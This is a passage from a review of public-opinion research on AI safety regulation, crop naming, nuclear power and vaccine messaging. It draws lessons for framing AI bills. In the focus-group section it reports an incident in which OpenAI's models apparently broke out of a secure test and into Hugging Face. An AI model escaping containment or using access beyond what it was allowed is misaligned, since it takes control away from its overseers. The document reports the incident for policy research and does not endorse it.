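Of the ten proposals, five are for safety and five are for innovation. Respondents chose three of the safety proposals, so the marginal mean for safety is 60%. They chose two of the innovation proposals, or 40%, a gap of 20 points. Rules from governments also have a marginal mean of 60% in the same choices.

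In the real experiment, safety led innovation by 12 points, about 56% to 44%. This gap was roughly four times as large as the one favouring governments over firms, or the one favouring international over national rules.

The 12 points understate how often people preferred safety when they had to choose between safety and innovation. In choices 4 and 5 of the example, both proposals have the same purpose, so one of them wins whatever the respondent thinks of safety. About 43% of the real pairs were like this. Excluding them implies that when one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, about 61% of people chose safety and 39% chose innovation.

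Respondents in all seven countries preferred safety, though in China the difference was not statistically significant. The other preferences varied more. Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by firms, the Chinese preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so people who preferred one kind of regulation usually didn't oppose the other.

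Lundgren and Tallberg kept the proposals simple so that people could compare them easily. The aim of "strengthening people's safety against AI harms" therefore came without the costs, exceptions and enforcement agency that a real bill would have. Respondents may also have disagreed about what safety meant. Someone worried about offensive chatbots and someone worried about bioweapons could both have chosen that aim.

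The same method could test whether support for a prohibition on superintelligence depends on when it would end. Researchers could describe prohibitions that differ only in whether they are permanent, end when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, or end when an independent auditor approves. If the marginal means were nearly equal, mistaking a conditional prohibition for a permanent one would probably reduce support only slightly. A large gap would show that people cared about the condition when they could see it, but researchers would need a second test to find out whether people noticed it in a headline.

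### Focus groups before and after a real incident

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that first-round participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. These included federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips.

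Conservatives were more receptive to particular measures than to the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. If larger studies confirm these reactions, a bill's supporters would do better to describe its requirements than to call it AI regulation.

The first script cited warnings from AI company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

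These groups can't prove that a real event persuades people where experts' warnings fail, because Engagious also changed the script in other ways between the rounds. It replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes, or a different mix of people, could have contributed to the better reception. Engagious also published no group sizes or percentages, and people in a group can influence one another.

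*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported the incident on 21 July, a week before the first round, so the two rounds also don't cleanly compare responses before and after the news. The important change was probably that participants in the second round heard about the incident from the script. To test the effect of this change, researchers could randomly assign participants to three large groups that hear the warnings, the incident or neither, with the rest of the script unchanged.

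### Whether events changed the answer

The MaxDiff ranking dates from October 2025, nine months before the incident, so existential risk might no longer come last. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people struggle to engage with extinction because nothing in their experience resembles it. They say the 1983 film *The Day After* could make nuclear war feel real partly because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. A real case of AI models escaping control could similarly make the danger easier to imagine. The reactions in the second round of focus groups fit this explanation, which Trippenbach and colleagues had not tested on AI.

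A pollster quoted in the magazine The Argument makes a similar point about abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. People's answers about a hypothetical AI disaster may predict their reactions to a real one just as poorly.

National polls show no clear surge in concern after July 2026. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was no higher in September than in May, though the question wording differed. Support for keeping AI under human control was already very high in June. The incident may have changed how seriously some people took catastrophe without changing these totals, especially if most of the public never heard of it. Repeating the MaxDiff survey with the same 18 messages would show whether existential risk had moved up the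 ranking.

People can accept that a danger is serious and still find a message about their job or their children more compelling, so a low rank did not mean that most people rejected the idea. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of the public agreed in earlier research that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other priorities mattered more.

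Direct arguments about extinction can also change some people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk on the subject. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and people who had known little about the arguments changed their estimates most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was the speaker, so the result can't show how the general public would respond.

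The case for starting with everyday harms is stronger for getting attention than for passing a particular law. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will lead to independent audits and safety tests before release, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that this concern might instead produce only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. A parent who supports an AI bill to protect children has no obvious reason to object when legislators remove the bill's rules for training frontier models.

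Campaigners can, however, talk about both everyday harms and extinction. Engagious's recommended script begins with jobs, children and privacy, then covers the real incident, then catastrophe, and ends with specific measures. Weapons of mass destruction are another possible starting point. They did better than existential risk in the MaxDiff survey, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and they are among the dangers that frontier safety rules are meant to prevent. A message about an AI system helping someone build such a weapon could therefore attract support for those rules without people having to imagine extinction.

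## Experiments with names and stated purposes: engineered crops and nuclear power

Promoters of an unpopular technology often hope that a better name or a clearer statement of its purpose will win public support. Experiments on AI have mostly varied the arguments for regulation rather than the names of proposals. Researchers have tested names and stated purposes more directly for engineered crops and nuclear power, which have faced public opposition for decades.

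### Three kinds of engineered crop

Plant scientists distinguish engineered crops partly by where any new genetic material comes from:

- A transgenic plant carries genetic material from a species it could not cross with. Some maize, for example, makes its own insecticide because it carries a gene from a soil bacterium.
- A cisgenic plant carries a gene from a plant it could cross with. Researchers have used a wild apple's gene to protect an eating apple against scab, a fungal disease. Breeders could move the same gene by ordinary crossing, but it would take them much longer.
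- A gene-edited plant has changes that scientists made in place, in its own DNA. They might switch off a gene that makes tomatoes soften, for instance, so that the fruit keeps for longer.

According to the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), laboratories can generally detect transgenic changes but sometimes can't tell an edited plant from one with a natural mutation. Inspectors therefore could not always enforce a label on gene-edited food by testing the food.

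### Whether acceptance follows the science

European consumers seem to care where a gene comes from. *Revisiting GMOs*, a 2013 survey of 3,002 people in Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, asked what they would pay for rice with different labels. People in all five countries would pay extra to avoid genetically modified (GM) rice, and everywhere except Spain they would pay more to avoid it than to avoid cisgenic rice.

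Bearth, Kaptan and Kessler (2022) found a similar preference for gene editing over transgenic modification in an online experiment with 490 people in the United Kingdom and 505 in Switzerland. But every participant read about both kinds of tomato, which invited comparison. Shoppers and newspaper readers usually encounter only one at a time and may not notice the difference. Acceptance also depended heavily on whether participants thought the technology was beneficial and how uncertain they considered the science.

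People don't necessarily rank techniques as a scientist would. *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries*, a review, describes a Japanese study in which consumers ranked foods from five breeding methods by safety. Conventional crossing came first and genetic modification last, with gene editing just above it. Consumers ranked gene editing below even mutagenesis, in which breeders use chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, then keep the useful plants. If precision reassured people, gene editing should have ranked above mutagenesis.

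### "Biotechnology", "genetic engineering" and "genetic modification"

Zahry and Besley (2019), in *Genetic engineering, genetic modification, or agricultural biotechnology*, ran two experiments to test whether the name alone matters. Randomly assigned groups answered the same questions with different terms for the technology.

The first compared "genetic engineering" with "genetic modification", and found that any effect of the name may depend on who uses it. When the term was "genetic engineering", people felt more in control of the technology if the information came from a consumer organisation than if it came from the government, a newspaper or no stated source.

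The second experiment added "agbiotech", short for agricultural biotechnology. People who read that term or "genetic engineering" saw more benefits, had more positive feelings and were more willing to buy the food than people who read "genetic modification". "Agbiotech" attracted the most support. An older US survey, Rutgers' *Public Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003), also found that "biotechnology" drew the most positive responses and "genetic modification" the most negative.

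The popular term, "agricultural biotechnology", is also the vaguest. It doesn't mention genes, and it can include much besides engineered crops, such as animal vaccines. Some people may have approved of it because they had something else in mind. If so, the experiment measured support for a different technology, and people understood the more popular name less well. Zahry and Besley did not test "bioengineered", the word now used on food labels under US federal law.

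### "Precision bred" in Britain

The British government chose the term "precision bred" for plants and animals with engineered changes that could also have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding. Parliament passed a law for England that uses the term in March 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in November 2025.

While the bill was before Parliament, the Food Standards Agency, which regulates food safety, commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to survey 4,177 UK adults (*Survey of public attitudes towards precision breeding*, 2022). Three-quarters had never heard of precision breeding, and only 8% said they knew what it was. After reading a short definition, 50% thought precision-bred food should be on sale and 29% thought it should not. Ipsos did not test the same definition under another name, so the poll can't show whether the name increased support.

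The survey did test the effect of reassurance. Before the question about sales, half of the respondents also read that the food would go on sale only after the agency and other government bodies had independently assessed its safety. Of these respondents, 48% thought it should be on sale, compared with 52% of those who hadn't read about the assessment. The gap was small but statistically significant. Instead of reassuring people, mentioning the assessment may have made some of them think there was something to worry about.

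Ipsos then held online workshops with 97 people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, each of whom attended two three-hour sessions. The Food Standards Agency's *Consumer perceptions of precision breeding* (2023) reports that participants associated "breeding" with livestock more than crops, which put some off because they found engineered animals less acceptable. Some suggested "grown", "cultivated" or even "engineered" instead. The word "mutation", used in explanations of the science, also alarmed people who knew little about it.

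Most participants liked the idea of a separate legal category for precision-bred food. Others called it "just a re-brand of genetic modification", or argued that any change to DNA should count as genetic modification. After hours of explanation and questions, these participants probably understood that the law would treat precision-bred and genetically modified organisms differently, but thought it shouldn't.

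Campaigners made the same complaint. GMWatch's *Food Standards Agency must require labels to ensure safety and transparency* calls "precision breeding" a misleading term that the government invented to hide that the products are genetically modified. The name gave opponents another argument, that the government was concealing something.

The term has not become familiar since. The Food Standards Agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026) found that in March 2026, 13% of 2,101 adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland had heard of precision breeding, and 5% said they knew what it was. The two surveys used different online panels, so the figures don't prove that awareness fell, but there is no sign that the new law made the term better known. About half (49%) accepted precision breeding in plants and 26% in animals.

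### The European Union's two categories

The European Union has written a similar distinction into law, under the less appealing name of "new genomic techniques" (NGTs). Since a 2018 court ruling, its rules for genetically modified organisms (GMOs) had applied to gene-edited plants as well as transgenic ones. The Parliament approved the new regulation on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*), but most of it will not apply until 2028.

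The regulation divides gene-edited and cisgenic plants into two categories, while transgenic plants stay under the old rules.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Transgenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic change | Could occur naturally or through conventional breeding | More complex, or gives an excluded trait | Adds material from a species that can't be crossed with the plant |
| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant qualifies | GMO risk assessment and authorisation | GMO risk assessment and authorisation |
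| Label | "NGT-1" on seed, but no GMO label on food | GMO label | GMO label |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Someone who knows the difference between gene-edited and transgenic crops still can't tell from that alone which rules apply. An edited plant can fall into either category, depending on the size and number of its changes and on its purpose. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide go into category 2, however small the change. Legislators excluded weedkiller-tolerant plants from category 1 because careless use of weedkillers can produce resistant weeds, and insecticide-producing plants because they can also harm pollinators and other useful insects.

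Even people who follow the subject closely can describe the rules inaccurately. Seed of category 1 plants must carry a label for farmers and breeders, and the European Commission must list the plants in a public database. Yet in AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026), Luigi Tozzi of the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe says that the plants will have "no labelling or traceability requirements whatsoever". He is right about the food that shoppers buy, which is probably what most of the public cares about.

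The British and European laws show that a fine distinction can become law without the public understanding it. Parliament adopted the term "precision bred" when three in four people had never heard of it. Both laws also loosened restrictions on an industry, so they didn't need public pressure to overcome business opposition, as a costly restriction on AI developers would.

### Describing what the technology is for

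Explaining a technology's purpose might work better than renaming it if a new name is easy to dismiss as a disguise. Tallapragada, Hardy and colleagues tested this with 1,467 US adults in *Impact of Abstract Versus Concrete Conceptualization of Genetic Modification (GM) Technology* (2021). Some randomly assigned groups considered the risks or benefits of genetic modification in general. Others considered ten specific uses, including rice with extra vitamin A to prevent blindness, pigs that produce low-fat bacon, and a way to help the last white rhinos breed. A control group did neither.

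People who had considered particular uses of genetic modification felt more positive about it than the control group, by 0.23 to 0.30 points on a model-based measure of emotion. Those who had considered it in general did not differ significantly from the control group. But considering particular uses did not clearly make people more willing to buy GM food. On a five-point scale, intention to buy it averaged about 2.78 in the three groups that considered particular uses, 2.71 in the three that considered the technology in general, and 2.60 in the control group. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.198).

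The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that concrete language improved intentions to buy. That claim rests on a statistical model in which describing particular uses improves people's feelings about the food, better feelings increase support, and support makes people more willing to buy. Tallapragada and colleagues randomised only the first step, so the later steps are correlations. People who already wanted to buy the food may have felt better about it for that reason.

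The groups given particular uses also answered questions about whether each use was useful, morally acceptable and likely to reach the market soon, and those questions could have affected their feelings as much as the concrete wording did. All ten uses were meant to be beneficial, so the experiment tested the effect of attractive purposes rather than of clear explanations in general. A concrete description of a use that people disliked might well reduce support.

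*Beyond GMOs*, a review of gene-edited crops, reports that consumers are more willing to accept the crops when the benefits, such as better nutrition or less pesticide, go to them or to the public. Acceptance falls when only producers or large companies benefit.

### Nuclear power without its name

Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, hid nuclear power's name in an experiment with 1,226 Americans to separate the dread it inspires from its actual risk. Participants chose a mix of energy sources for the country. They supported more nuclear power when they compared the sources' risks without knowing which source was which, as Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* explains.

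In a talk before the paper appeared, Abdulla (2018) described the increase as large and statistically significant, even though the unnamed technology still carried its risk of catastrophe. Meeting the extra demand would have required more than 40 new US plants beyond the 99 then operating.

The result shows that the word "nuclear" reduces support for the technology, but it doesn't show that dread is the only reason. The name may also remind people of radioactive waste, nuclear weapons or cost overruns, and hiding it removes those reminders along with the dread. Someone who chose less nuclear power because the United States has no permanent store for its most dangerous waste would be using relevant knowledge that an accident rate doesn't include.

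Public acceptance would not have been enough to get the plants built either. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) commented that bigger obstacles such as huge costs, rather than fear, were holding nuclear power back at the time.

### Reluctant acceptance

In Britain in the 2000s, supporters of nuclear power began to present it as an answer to climate change. Karen Bickerstaff and colleagues studied how people responded to this new purpose in 2008, using focus groups and a national survey. Many people in the focus groups became less opposed to nuclear power when they considered it alongside climate change, but they did not come to like it. The researchers called this "reluctant acceptance".

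Adam Corner and colleagues followed this up in 2011 with a survey of 1,822 British people. In general, those who worried more about climate change were less likely to favour nuclear power. However, when the questions let people say that they disliked nuclear power but would accept it under certain conditions, those who worried more were more likely to support it. Corner and colleagues concluded that worry about climate change would increase acceptance of nuclear power only once people thought their preferred options had run out.

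The two studies show that a yes-or-no question can miss conditional support. They also suggest that this support is fragile, because it depends on people believing there is no better option. If wind and solar power became cheap enough to make nuclear power unnecessary, a reluctant supporter would have a good reason to oppose it again. Neither study was a controlled experiment, so they can't show how much the climate argument changed anyone's mind.

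### People who refuse whatever the benefits

Some opponents of genetically modified food may not be weighing its benefits at all. In 2016 the psychologists Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported a survey of Americans in which 64% opposed such food. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks. These "absolute" opponents made up 45% of the whole sample. They were generally more easily disgusted than other respondents, and more disgusted by the thought of eating engineered food. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions after the researchers accounted for views on risks and benefits.

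If these people meant what they said, a clearer distinction would help only by convincing them that the food was not genetically modified at all. Some participants in the Food Standards Agency's workshops rejected that claim. Participants also raised worries about "playing god" with DNA, though these were not necessarily the same people.

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein disputed in a published reply that the opposition was absolute. They reanalysed the data and found that perceived harm predicted the moral judgments of the supposed absolutists about 30 times better than disgust did. People who believe something has no benefits can easily agree that it should be banned whatever its benefits. On this view, respondents were predicting what they would think, and real evidence of benefits might still persuade them.

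The results from Tallapragada and colleagues give the critics some support. On a five-point scale, participants' average willingness to approve more nutritious grain for poor countries was 3.80, compared with 3.23 for grass that needs less mowing. Both are engineered plants, so the purpose made a difference. But an average can rise even if a large minority doesn't change its answers. A better test would offer declared absolutists steadily larger benefits and record how many changed their answers.

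### Predictions for AI proposals

The crop studies suggest that people can tell a conditional pause from a ban when they see the two side by side. A conjoint experiment, which shows people pairs of proposals, could therefore overstate how much the condition matters to someone who reads a single headline. Researchers should also show each version to a separate group.

A new name could improve attitudes to a proposal, but the most popular name may hide what the proposal does. If a "Responsible AI Act" polled better than a "Frontier AI Licensing Act" with the same text, some of its supporters might not know that it required licences, and opponents would soon tell them. A name that comes from industry is especially easy to criticise as rebranding. Critics could treat "pacing", the word that Amodei and many employees of AI companies prefer, much as GMWatch treats "precision breeding".

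Mentioning an independent auditor might not raise support for a pause, if people respond as they did to the Food Standards Agency's safety check. This prediction is weak, because most Americans already worry about AI and want more oversight of it, so they may see an auditor as a reason to support a pause rather than a sign of danger.

Reluctant acceptance is most relevant to the use of AI systems in alignment research. Someone who distrusts AI might accept this research if people checked it and no slower, safer method were available. A pollster who asked only "Do you support using AI to make AI safe?" would miss this conditional support. Companies that wanted it would have to show that the alternatives had failed, and many supporters of a pause would say that nobody has tried pausing, the obvious alternative.

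In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 30% of respondents said that superhuman AI should never be developed. If they hold this view as a moral absolute, making the conditions of a prohibition clearer could lose their support, because they would learn that the prohibition might end. If Gray and Schein are right about such answers, many of these respondents would accept the conditions once they believed that the danger could be removed.

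The main weakness in the comparison is that the experiments on crops and nuclear power tested ways to make people accept a technology, whereas most proposals for AI safety would restrict one. Dread of the word "nuclear" reduces support for building reactors, but a similar reaction to "superintelligence" could increase support for prohibiting it. The nuclear result predicts public resistance mainly to proposals that require people to trust AI, such as automated alignment research.

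Food also differs from AI policy because a shopper who dislikes an engineered tomato can often buy a different one, while a law on frontier models applies to everyone. "Genetic modification" had also been controversial for decades by the time most of these researchers tested the term. Terms such as "frontier model" and "alignment" are newer to the public, so the first explanations that people widely hear could affect opinion more than renaming engineered food did so late.

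## Experiments with explanation, correction and disclosure: vaccines and engineered food

Instead of renaming a misunderstood proposal, its supporters can correct the false belief, explain how the proposal works, or admit its drawbacks. Researchers have tried all three approaches with vaccines and engineered food. They have also tried having a doctor present a vaccine as routine, without explanation.

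Most of these experiments concern private choices, such as whether to vaccinate a child. One concerns a plan for a nuclear power plant, which makes it the most similar to a vote on an AI bill.

### Correcting a false belief

In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. The journal retracted it in 2010, but many parents still believed in the link. *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) tested four messages on 1,759 American parents in summer 2011. One randomly chosen group read a correction, taken almost word for word from a government website, explaining the lack of evidence for the link. Other groups read about the symptoms of the three diseases, read a mother's account of her baby's hospital stay with measles, or saw pictures of sick children. A control group read about feeding birds.

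The correction reduced the false belief. Among the third of parents with the least favourable views of vaccines, the estimated share who strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism fell from 8.9% to 5.1%. But in that third, the share who said they would be very likely to give MMR to another child also fell, from 70% to 45%. The correction had no significant effect on the intentions of other parents, nearly all of whom already planned to vaccinate.

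The other three messages did not raise parents' intentions to vaccinate either. The pictures strengthened belief in the autism link, and the mother's story made parents think serious side effects were more likely.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest that hesitant parents defended their attitude by thinking of other concerns. Someone who dislikes an audited pause and learns that it isn't a ban could likewise start worrying about the cost of audits or competition from China.

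The evidence for the drop from 70% to 45% is limited. The least favourable third contained 678 parents spread over five groups, so the comparison involves only about 270 people. The parents also reported what they would do for a hypothetical future child, and their actual vaccination decisions were not checked.

### How often corrections backfire

Researchers use "backfire" for two results. A correction can strengthen the false belief it was meant to remove. It can also remove the belief but make people less inclined to take the recommended action, as the MMR correction did.

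The first result, in which a correction strengthens a false belief, now looks rare. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for it in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, many of them highly partisan, and found no correction that reliably had this effect. There is less research on the second result. Nyhan and Reifler reported a similar drop in intentions to vaccinate after correcting a myth about the flu vaccine, but Kathryn Haglin repeated that experiment in 2017 and did not find the drop. Nyhan has since written that backfire effects are rare.

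Some smaller studies still find that attempts to persuade people about vaccines fail or backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* (2017) tested a booklet, adapted from the World Health Organization's website, that set ten myths about vaccines beside ten facts. A week later, its readers believed more strongly that vaccines cause autism. Two other strategies, one using pictures of sick children, also failed. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* (2017) tried to make parents less defensive by having them reflect on values that matter to them, but this did not increase their intention to vaccinate.

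These results give AI campaigners little reason to fear that correcting a misreading of a bill will spread it. The more likely problem is that people will accept the correction but keep their opinion of the bill.

### Reporting what scientists agree on

A correction may be more persuasive if it comes from nearly all the experts. In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments in which people learned that scientists agree about climate change, genetically modified food or vaccines. They measured effects in standard deviations to compare results from different scales.

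A single message raised people's estimate of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a message gave a higher estimate of the consensus than 71% of those who had not seen one, but believed the facts more strongly than just 55% of them.

The results for climate change and engineered food were very similar. There were too few experiments on vaccines to support a conclusion about them.

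People can believe a fact without supporting a related policy. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed consensus messages to some of their 10,527 participants. The messages greatly improved people's knowledge of the consensus and slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but did not directly increase support for public action.

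News of a scientific consensus may correct more false beliefs if people first learn why a consensus deserves attention. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) studied 1,500 Americans with false beliefs. They taught some of them the value of scientific consensus and how to recognise it, then showed them a news article reporting one. For engineered food, the lesson and article together corrected more false beliefs than the article alone. The lesson had no clear added effect for climate change, where opinions are more closely tied to party.

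Campaigners can't use this method to argue that advanced AI is dangerous, because experts disagree about how dangerous it is. But they could use it to explain what a bill says. For example, if lawyers on both sides agreed that a bill would let companies resume training after an audit, campaigners could report that consensus.

### Teaching how the technology works

The best evidence that explanation can change attitudes comes from a longer experiment. In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) recruited 231 American undergraduates to take a five-week online course for extra credit. In the first and last weeks, the students answered questions about genetically modified food. In the three weeks between, a randomly chosen half learned about genes, DNA and how scientists modify them, while the other half learned about nutrition. Each session took about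 20 minutes.

The genetics lessons did not include any claim that engineered food was safe, and they encouraged students to make up their own minds. Earlier researchers had tried to persuade people that the food was safe and beneficial, and people's opinions had become more polarised as a result.

| Average score | Genetics lessons: before and after | Nutrition lessons: before and after |
|---|---|---|
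| Knowledge (14 questions) | 4.77 to 6.32 | 4.48 to 5.20 |
| Favourable attitude | 4.60 to 5.06 | 4.52 to 4.55 |
| Perceived risk | 3.67 to 3.07 | 3.64 to 3.52 |

By the end, the two groups differed by 0.41 standard deviations in attitude and 0.35 in perceived risk. These differences are about three times the effect of a consensus message on belief, though the outcomes differ. Students who took the genetics lessons also became more willing to eat modified food. Their automatic associations, which the researchers measured with a timed sorting task, did not change.

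The students' attitudes improved even though they still got fewer than half of the knowledge questions right. A little knowledge may have been enough, or an hour of calm, friendly material may have made the subject feel less threatening, regardless of how much the students remembered.

The analysis covers 160 students, and the researchers did not test whether the change lasted beyond the fifth week. Students who spend a month on genetics lessons may also guess what the researchers hope to hear. Even so, the study is better evidence than surveys that only correlate knowledge with approval, and it suggests critics have been too quick to dismiss the deficit model for engineered food. McPhetres and colleagues warn that the approach may not work for subjects as ideological as climate change.

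The practical obstacle is that hardly any voters will spend an hour learning how a frontier model works before forming a view of a bill, though legislative staff, reporters and members of a citizens' assembly might.

### Admitting the drawbacks

Disclosure means telling people about a proposal's flaws and uncertainties as well as its benefits. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many scientists urged governments to be completely open about the new vaccines, while politicians worried that openness would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

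In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues found that both were partly right. They randomly gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine. Some openly described neutral or good features, some openly described bad ones (for example, that the vaccine was less effective than a flu vaccine), and some were vague and reassuring, with phrases such as "sufficiently effective".

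Openness about a vaccine's bad features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen calls the hesitancy that follows honest bad news "reason-based", which means the authorities can still explain why people should accept the vaccine.

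Some of the drop in acceptance is reasonable, because people who learn that a vaccine works less well than they assumed should want it a little less. The size of the drop should therefore depend on how bad the news is, and more detail doesn't always lower acceptance. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* (2021) reports two online experiments in which detailed information of this kind had little impact on people's intentions.

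*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared official persuasive texts with balanced rewrites. The rewrites gave risks as well as benefits, stated how good the evidence was, and addressed likely misunderstandings in advance. In a study of 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a Covid-19 vaccine, people trusted the two versions about equally and were equally likely to say they would get vaccinated.

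In the second study, 1,034 British participants judged a public policy, the building of a new nuclear power plant. They trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one, by 0.17 standard deviations, but those who read the persuasive text were more likely to support the plant. The researchers had no control group that read nothing, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised support, the balanced text lowered it, or both.

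The vaccine study may have found no difference in intentions because most participants already had a firm and favourable view. Few people have a firm view of a particular power plant, and probably even fewer of a rule for frontier models, so one-sided advocacy could sway more people on those subjects. But it also alienates the people a campaign most needs to win over. In both studies, those who began with a negative view of the subject trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one, while strong supporters of vaccines trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

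### Support now and trust later

A balanced message may reduce support for a proposal at first but protect that support when bad news arrives. Two British experiments from late 2020 tested this by giving people bad news after an initial message.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then learned that the best research put the vaccine's effectiveness closer to 40%.

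Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, so the confident announcement had gained nothing. Afterwards, trust and willingness each fell by 0.34 standard deviations more in the group that had heard the confident announcement, even though the true figure was also below the range given in the cautious one. The announcements also differed in what they promised about restrictions, so the experiment supports avoiding overpromising as much as it supports giving ranges.

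In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested the effect of adding a range to an estimate. All of the 2,165 adults in their experiment except a control group saw an estimate of a vaccine's effectiveness or safety, and some also saw a range around it. Adding the range did not make people less willing to be vaccinated. Participants then saw an updated estimate at the bad end of the range. After this update, those who had been warned that effectiveness might be that low were more willing to be vaccinated than those who had seen a single number. The pattern for safety was similar but not statistically significant.

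In both experiments, participants received the bad news a few minutes after the first message, so neither can show how trust holds up over the months that a bill spends in a legislature.

Whether balance is worth its cost depends on how likely the drawback is to come out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-sided campaign would win a bill 60% support and a balanced one 57%. If the drawback becomes public, support falls by 12 points after the one-sided campaign and by 4 after the balanced one. With *q* as the chance that this happens before the vote, expected support is:

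- one-sided campaign: 60 − 12*q*
- balanced campaign: 57 − 4*q*

The two are equal when *q* is 3/8, or about 38%, and balance does better above that. A contested AI bill has opponents who are paid to find and publicise its drawbacks, so *q* will usually be close to 1. A bill that few people are watching might reach a vote before anyone raises the drawback, but its supporters would then have to defend the law when someone did.

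Disclosing uncertainty is harder for AI in one respect. Reviewing earlier research, Stedtnitz and colleagues note that people react worst to uncertainty caused by disagreement among experts, and much less badly to uncertainty caused by limited data. People also accept a numerical range more readily than a vague admission of uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty about advanced AI is disagreement among experts, and there are credible numerical ranges for few of its dangers.

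### Announcing instead of explaining

Clinicians can also skip the explanation. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes several cancers, and US guidelines recommend vaccinating children against it at 11 or 12. A clinician can open a discussion about the vaccine with a parent, or can make a statement that presumes the parent will want it, which *Exploring primary care health professionals' perceived influence of their communication* (2026) calls a presumptive announcement. For example, the clinician might say that the child is due for three vaccines today, including one for HPV.

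In 2015 the psychologist Noel Brewer and colleagues compared the two approaches in a randomised trial in North Carolina, published in 2017. They gave some clinics an hour of training in announcements, some an hour in open-ended conversations, and some no training, then used the state's immunisation registry to follow 17,173 patients aged 11 or 12. Over six months, the share of patients who had started the vaccine rose by 5.4 percentage points more in the clinics trained in announcements than in the untrained ones. The clinics trained in conversations did no better than the untrained ones.

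This trial is stronger evidence than any of the experiments on intentions because it measured actual vaccinations. *Why is announcement training more effective than conversation training* (Malo, Hall and colleagues, 2018), which Brewer co-wrote, investigates the reason. A plausible explanation is that parents take an open question as a sign that there is something to decide, and an announcement as a sign that the vaccine is normal.

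Explanation still helps parents who object. The review *What Is the State-of-the-Art in Clinical Trials on Vaccine Hesitancy 2015–2020?* describes an experiment with 762 mothers who did not intend to have their child vaccinated against HPV. All of them watched a video of a presumptive recommendation, which assumes the parent will agree to the vaccine, and some also watched videos that answered their concerns. Mothers who saw answers to all their concerns became more willing to vaccinate than those who saw only the recommendation.

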